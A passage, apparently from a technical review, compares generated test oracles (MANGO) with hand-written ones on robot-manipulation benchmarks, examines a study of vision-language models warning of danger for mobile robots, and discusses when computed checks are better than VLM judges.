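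| Benchmark | Agreement | Passing runs flagged as failures | Failing runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO_10 | 98% | 8 of 316 (3%) | 0 of 474 |
| RoboCasa | 87% | 158 of 734 (22%) | 97 of 1,290 (8%) |
| Both | 91% | 166 of 1,050 (16%) | 97 of 1,764 (5%) |

MANGO has a high rate of flagged passes on RoboCasa, which the overall agreement does not show. Valle and colleagues examined all 263 disagreements and found that some were not MANGO's errors. Its clear mistakes include 85 flagged passes on RoboCasa, where the generated oracles gave the simulator's functions the wrong inputs. The eight flagged passes on LIBERO_10 were similar mistakes, in which checks for a closed door named the wrong object.

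In other cases, the generated oracle detected something that the hand-written one couldn't. For example, one robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, then pushed it in by closing the door. The final state was correct, but the robot had never placed the bottle inside. Valle and colleagues count 48 disagreements of this kind, although their results table shows only 25 for the tasks concerned. Such a run should count as a failure if the bottle could break, but not if the task only requires the bottle to end up in the cabinet.

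The accepted failures are also open to interpretation. In 48 of the 97, all from one task, the object bounced out of its container after the robot had put it in. Valle and colleagues blame unrealistic physics in the simulator and consider MANGO's verdict correct. But the object was not in the container at the end, and an oracle that marks a step as complete can miss a later reversal unless it also checks the final state. Most of the remaining cases involved objects that stuck to the robot's hand in the simulator.

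MANGO also reports which step failed first. Valle and colleagues checked 336 failed runs by hand and found that it was right every time on LIBERO_10 and 70% of the time on RoboCasa. In an earlier round of experiments, it identified the right step in only 39% of cases, partly because LIBERO's function for detecting a lifted object measured height from the floor, so an object resting on the table could count as lifted. Valle and colleagues corrected this function and another that measured the distance to the robot's hand, then repeated the tests. Overall agreement rose from 88% to 91%, although on RoboCasa it fell from 90% to 87%.

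### Predicting danger before it happens

VISOR and MANGO check whether a robot has failed. In a November 2026 study, Farooq and colleagues instead asked whether a VLM could warn of danger while the robot still had time to stop. Besides PAL's recordings of the TIAGo, they used HuRoN, in which a robot drives indoors among people, and CrowdBot, recorded outdoors in crowds. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision between 2 and 32 recent camera images, with or without data on the robot's movement and its distance to obstacles.

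A prediction of "potentially unsafe" counted as a warning. Its lead time is the time from the warning to the start of the unsafe event, and the robot needs at least

required time = reaction time + speed / braking rate + safety margin

A robot travelling at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared takes one second to stop. With half a second for the reaction and another half-second of margin, it needs two seconds of warning. Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as too late if it left less than the required time, and too early if it came more than a set interval before that deadline. If the interval is five seconds, a warning for this robot must come two to seven seconds before the event.

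The table shows three of the best set-ups for the 86 unsafe events, with the five-second interval.

| Set-up | In time | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

With six images, InternVL warned before 84 of the 86 events, but only 18 of those warnings came at a useful time. Farooq and colleagues don't report how often the models warned when no danger followed, but their other figures give a minimum for the number of moments InternVL wrongly flagged. With six images, it labelled 54.29% of the 34,912 moments correctly, or about 18,950. Even if all of these were safe moments, it must have labelled about 6,000 of the 24,996 safe moments, or 24%, as potentially unsafe or unsafe.

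A model that warns this often will, by chance, give a warning before most events. If it flagged 24% of moments at random, any ten moments would have a 94% chance of including at least one warning. A robot that braked at every warning would stop so often that it could hardly work.

Qwen raised fewer false alarms in at least one set-up. With 32 images and no sensor data, it wrongly flagged about 8% of safe moments, but it recognised only 31% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Its best overall accuracy was 73.4%, while a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%.

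The study didn't include a simple distance rule for comparison. If the TIAGo drives at 0.5 metres per second towards a shelf, a rule that warns at 1.35 metres gives two seconds' notice before the robot reaches the unsafe limit of 0.35 metres. Such a rule can't warn in advance of a worker stepping out from behind the shelf. A camera might show the worker's shadow or an open door, so a VLM would be most useful in such cases, but the results don't separate them from ordinary approaches.

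### Which requirements suit which kind of verdict

A computed verdict is better whenever the simulator records the data needed to check the requirement, such as contact with a person, minimum distance, speed, time to the goal or whether an object is inside a box. A distance check also gives the search a margin to reduce, whereas VISOR labels both a near miss and a flawless run "Successful". VISOR's confidence can't serve as a margin either, because it hardly varies.

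The choice of computed check still matters. A contact sensor suits a rule against touching people, but it gives no signal until the robot has touched someone, and it cannot distinguish a light brush from a hard impact unless it also records force. A distance threshold can detect a close pass, but only if the distance is measured from the right points on the robot and the person. A computed distance can also miss collisions, as in the MORLOT experiment, but engineers can correct such an error once and recalculate every stored run. They may not be able to find a pattern in a VLM judge's mistakes that would let them do the same.

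MANGO's approach suits large sets of tasks that have clear physical results, where writing every check by hand would take too long. It needs a simulator with suitable functions, and its current oracles don't cover smooth movement, contact force or collisions along the way. An engineer should test each new oracle on a few runs with known results before using it in a search.

Using a VLM as the judge makes most sense when no usable measurement exists, as with videos of physical robots without position data, or a requirement that a robot pass people politely. Even then, the model should help a person choose which recordings to watch, and the search shouldn't use its verdicts as a reward until someone has measured its false-alarm rate on similar runs. VISOR's error rates come from simulated robot arms, so they are a poor basis for predicting how well a VLM would judge a warehouse robot among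 people.
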